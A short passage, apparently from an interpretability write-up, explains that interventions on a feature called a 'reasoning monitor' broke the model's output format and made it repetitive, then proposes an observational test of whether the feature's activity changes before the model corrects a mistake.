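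But these interventions seem to have broken the model. It almost never gave an answer in the required format, and its output became much more repetitive, so the result may not apply to ordinary reasoning. Intervening on any sufficiently active feature might have had similar effects. A gentler test of the "reasoning monitor" would track the feature, without intervening, across many traces for the same problem and check whether its activity changes shortly before the model corrects a mistake.
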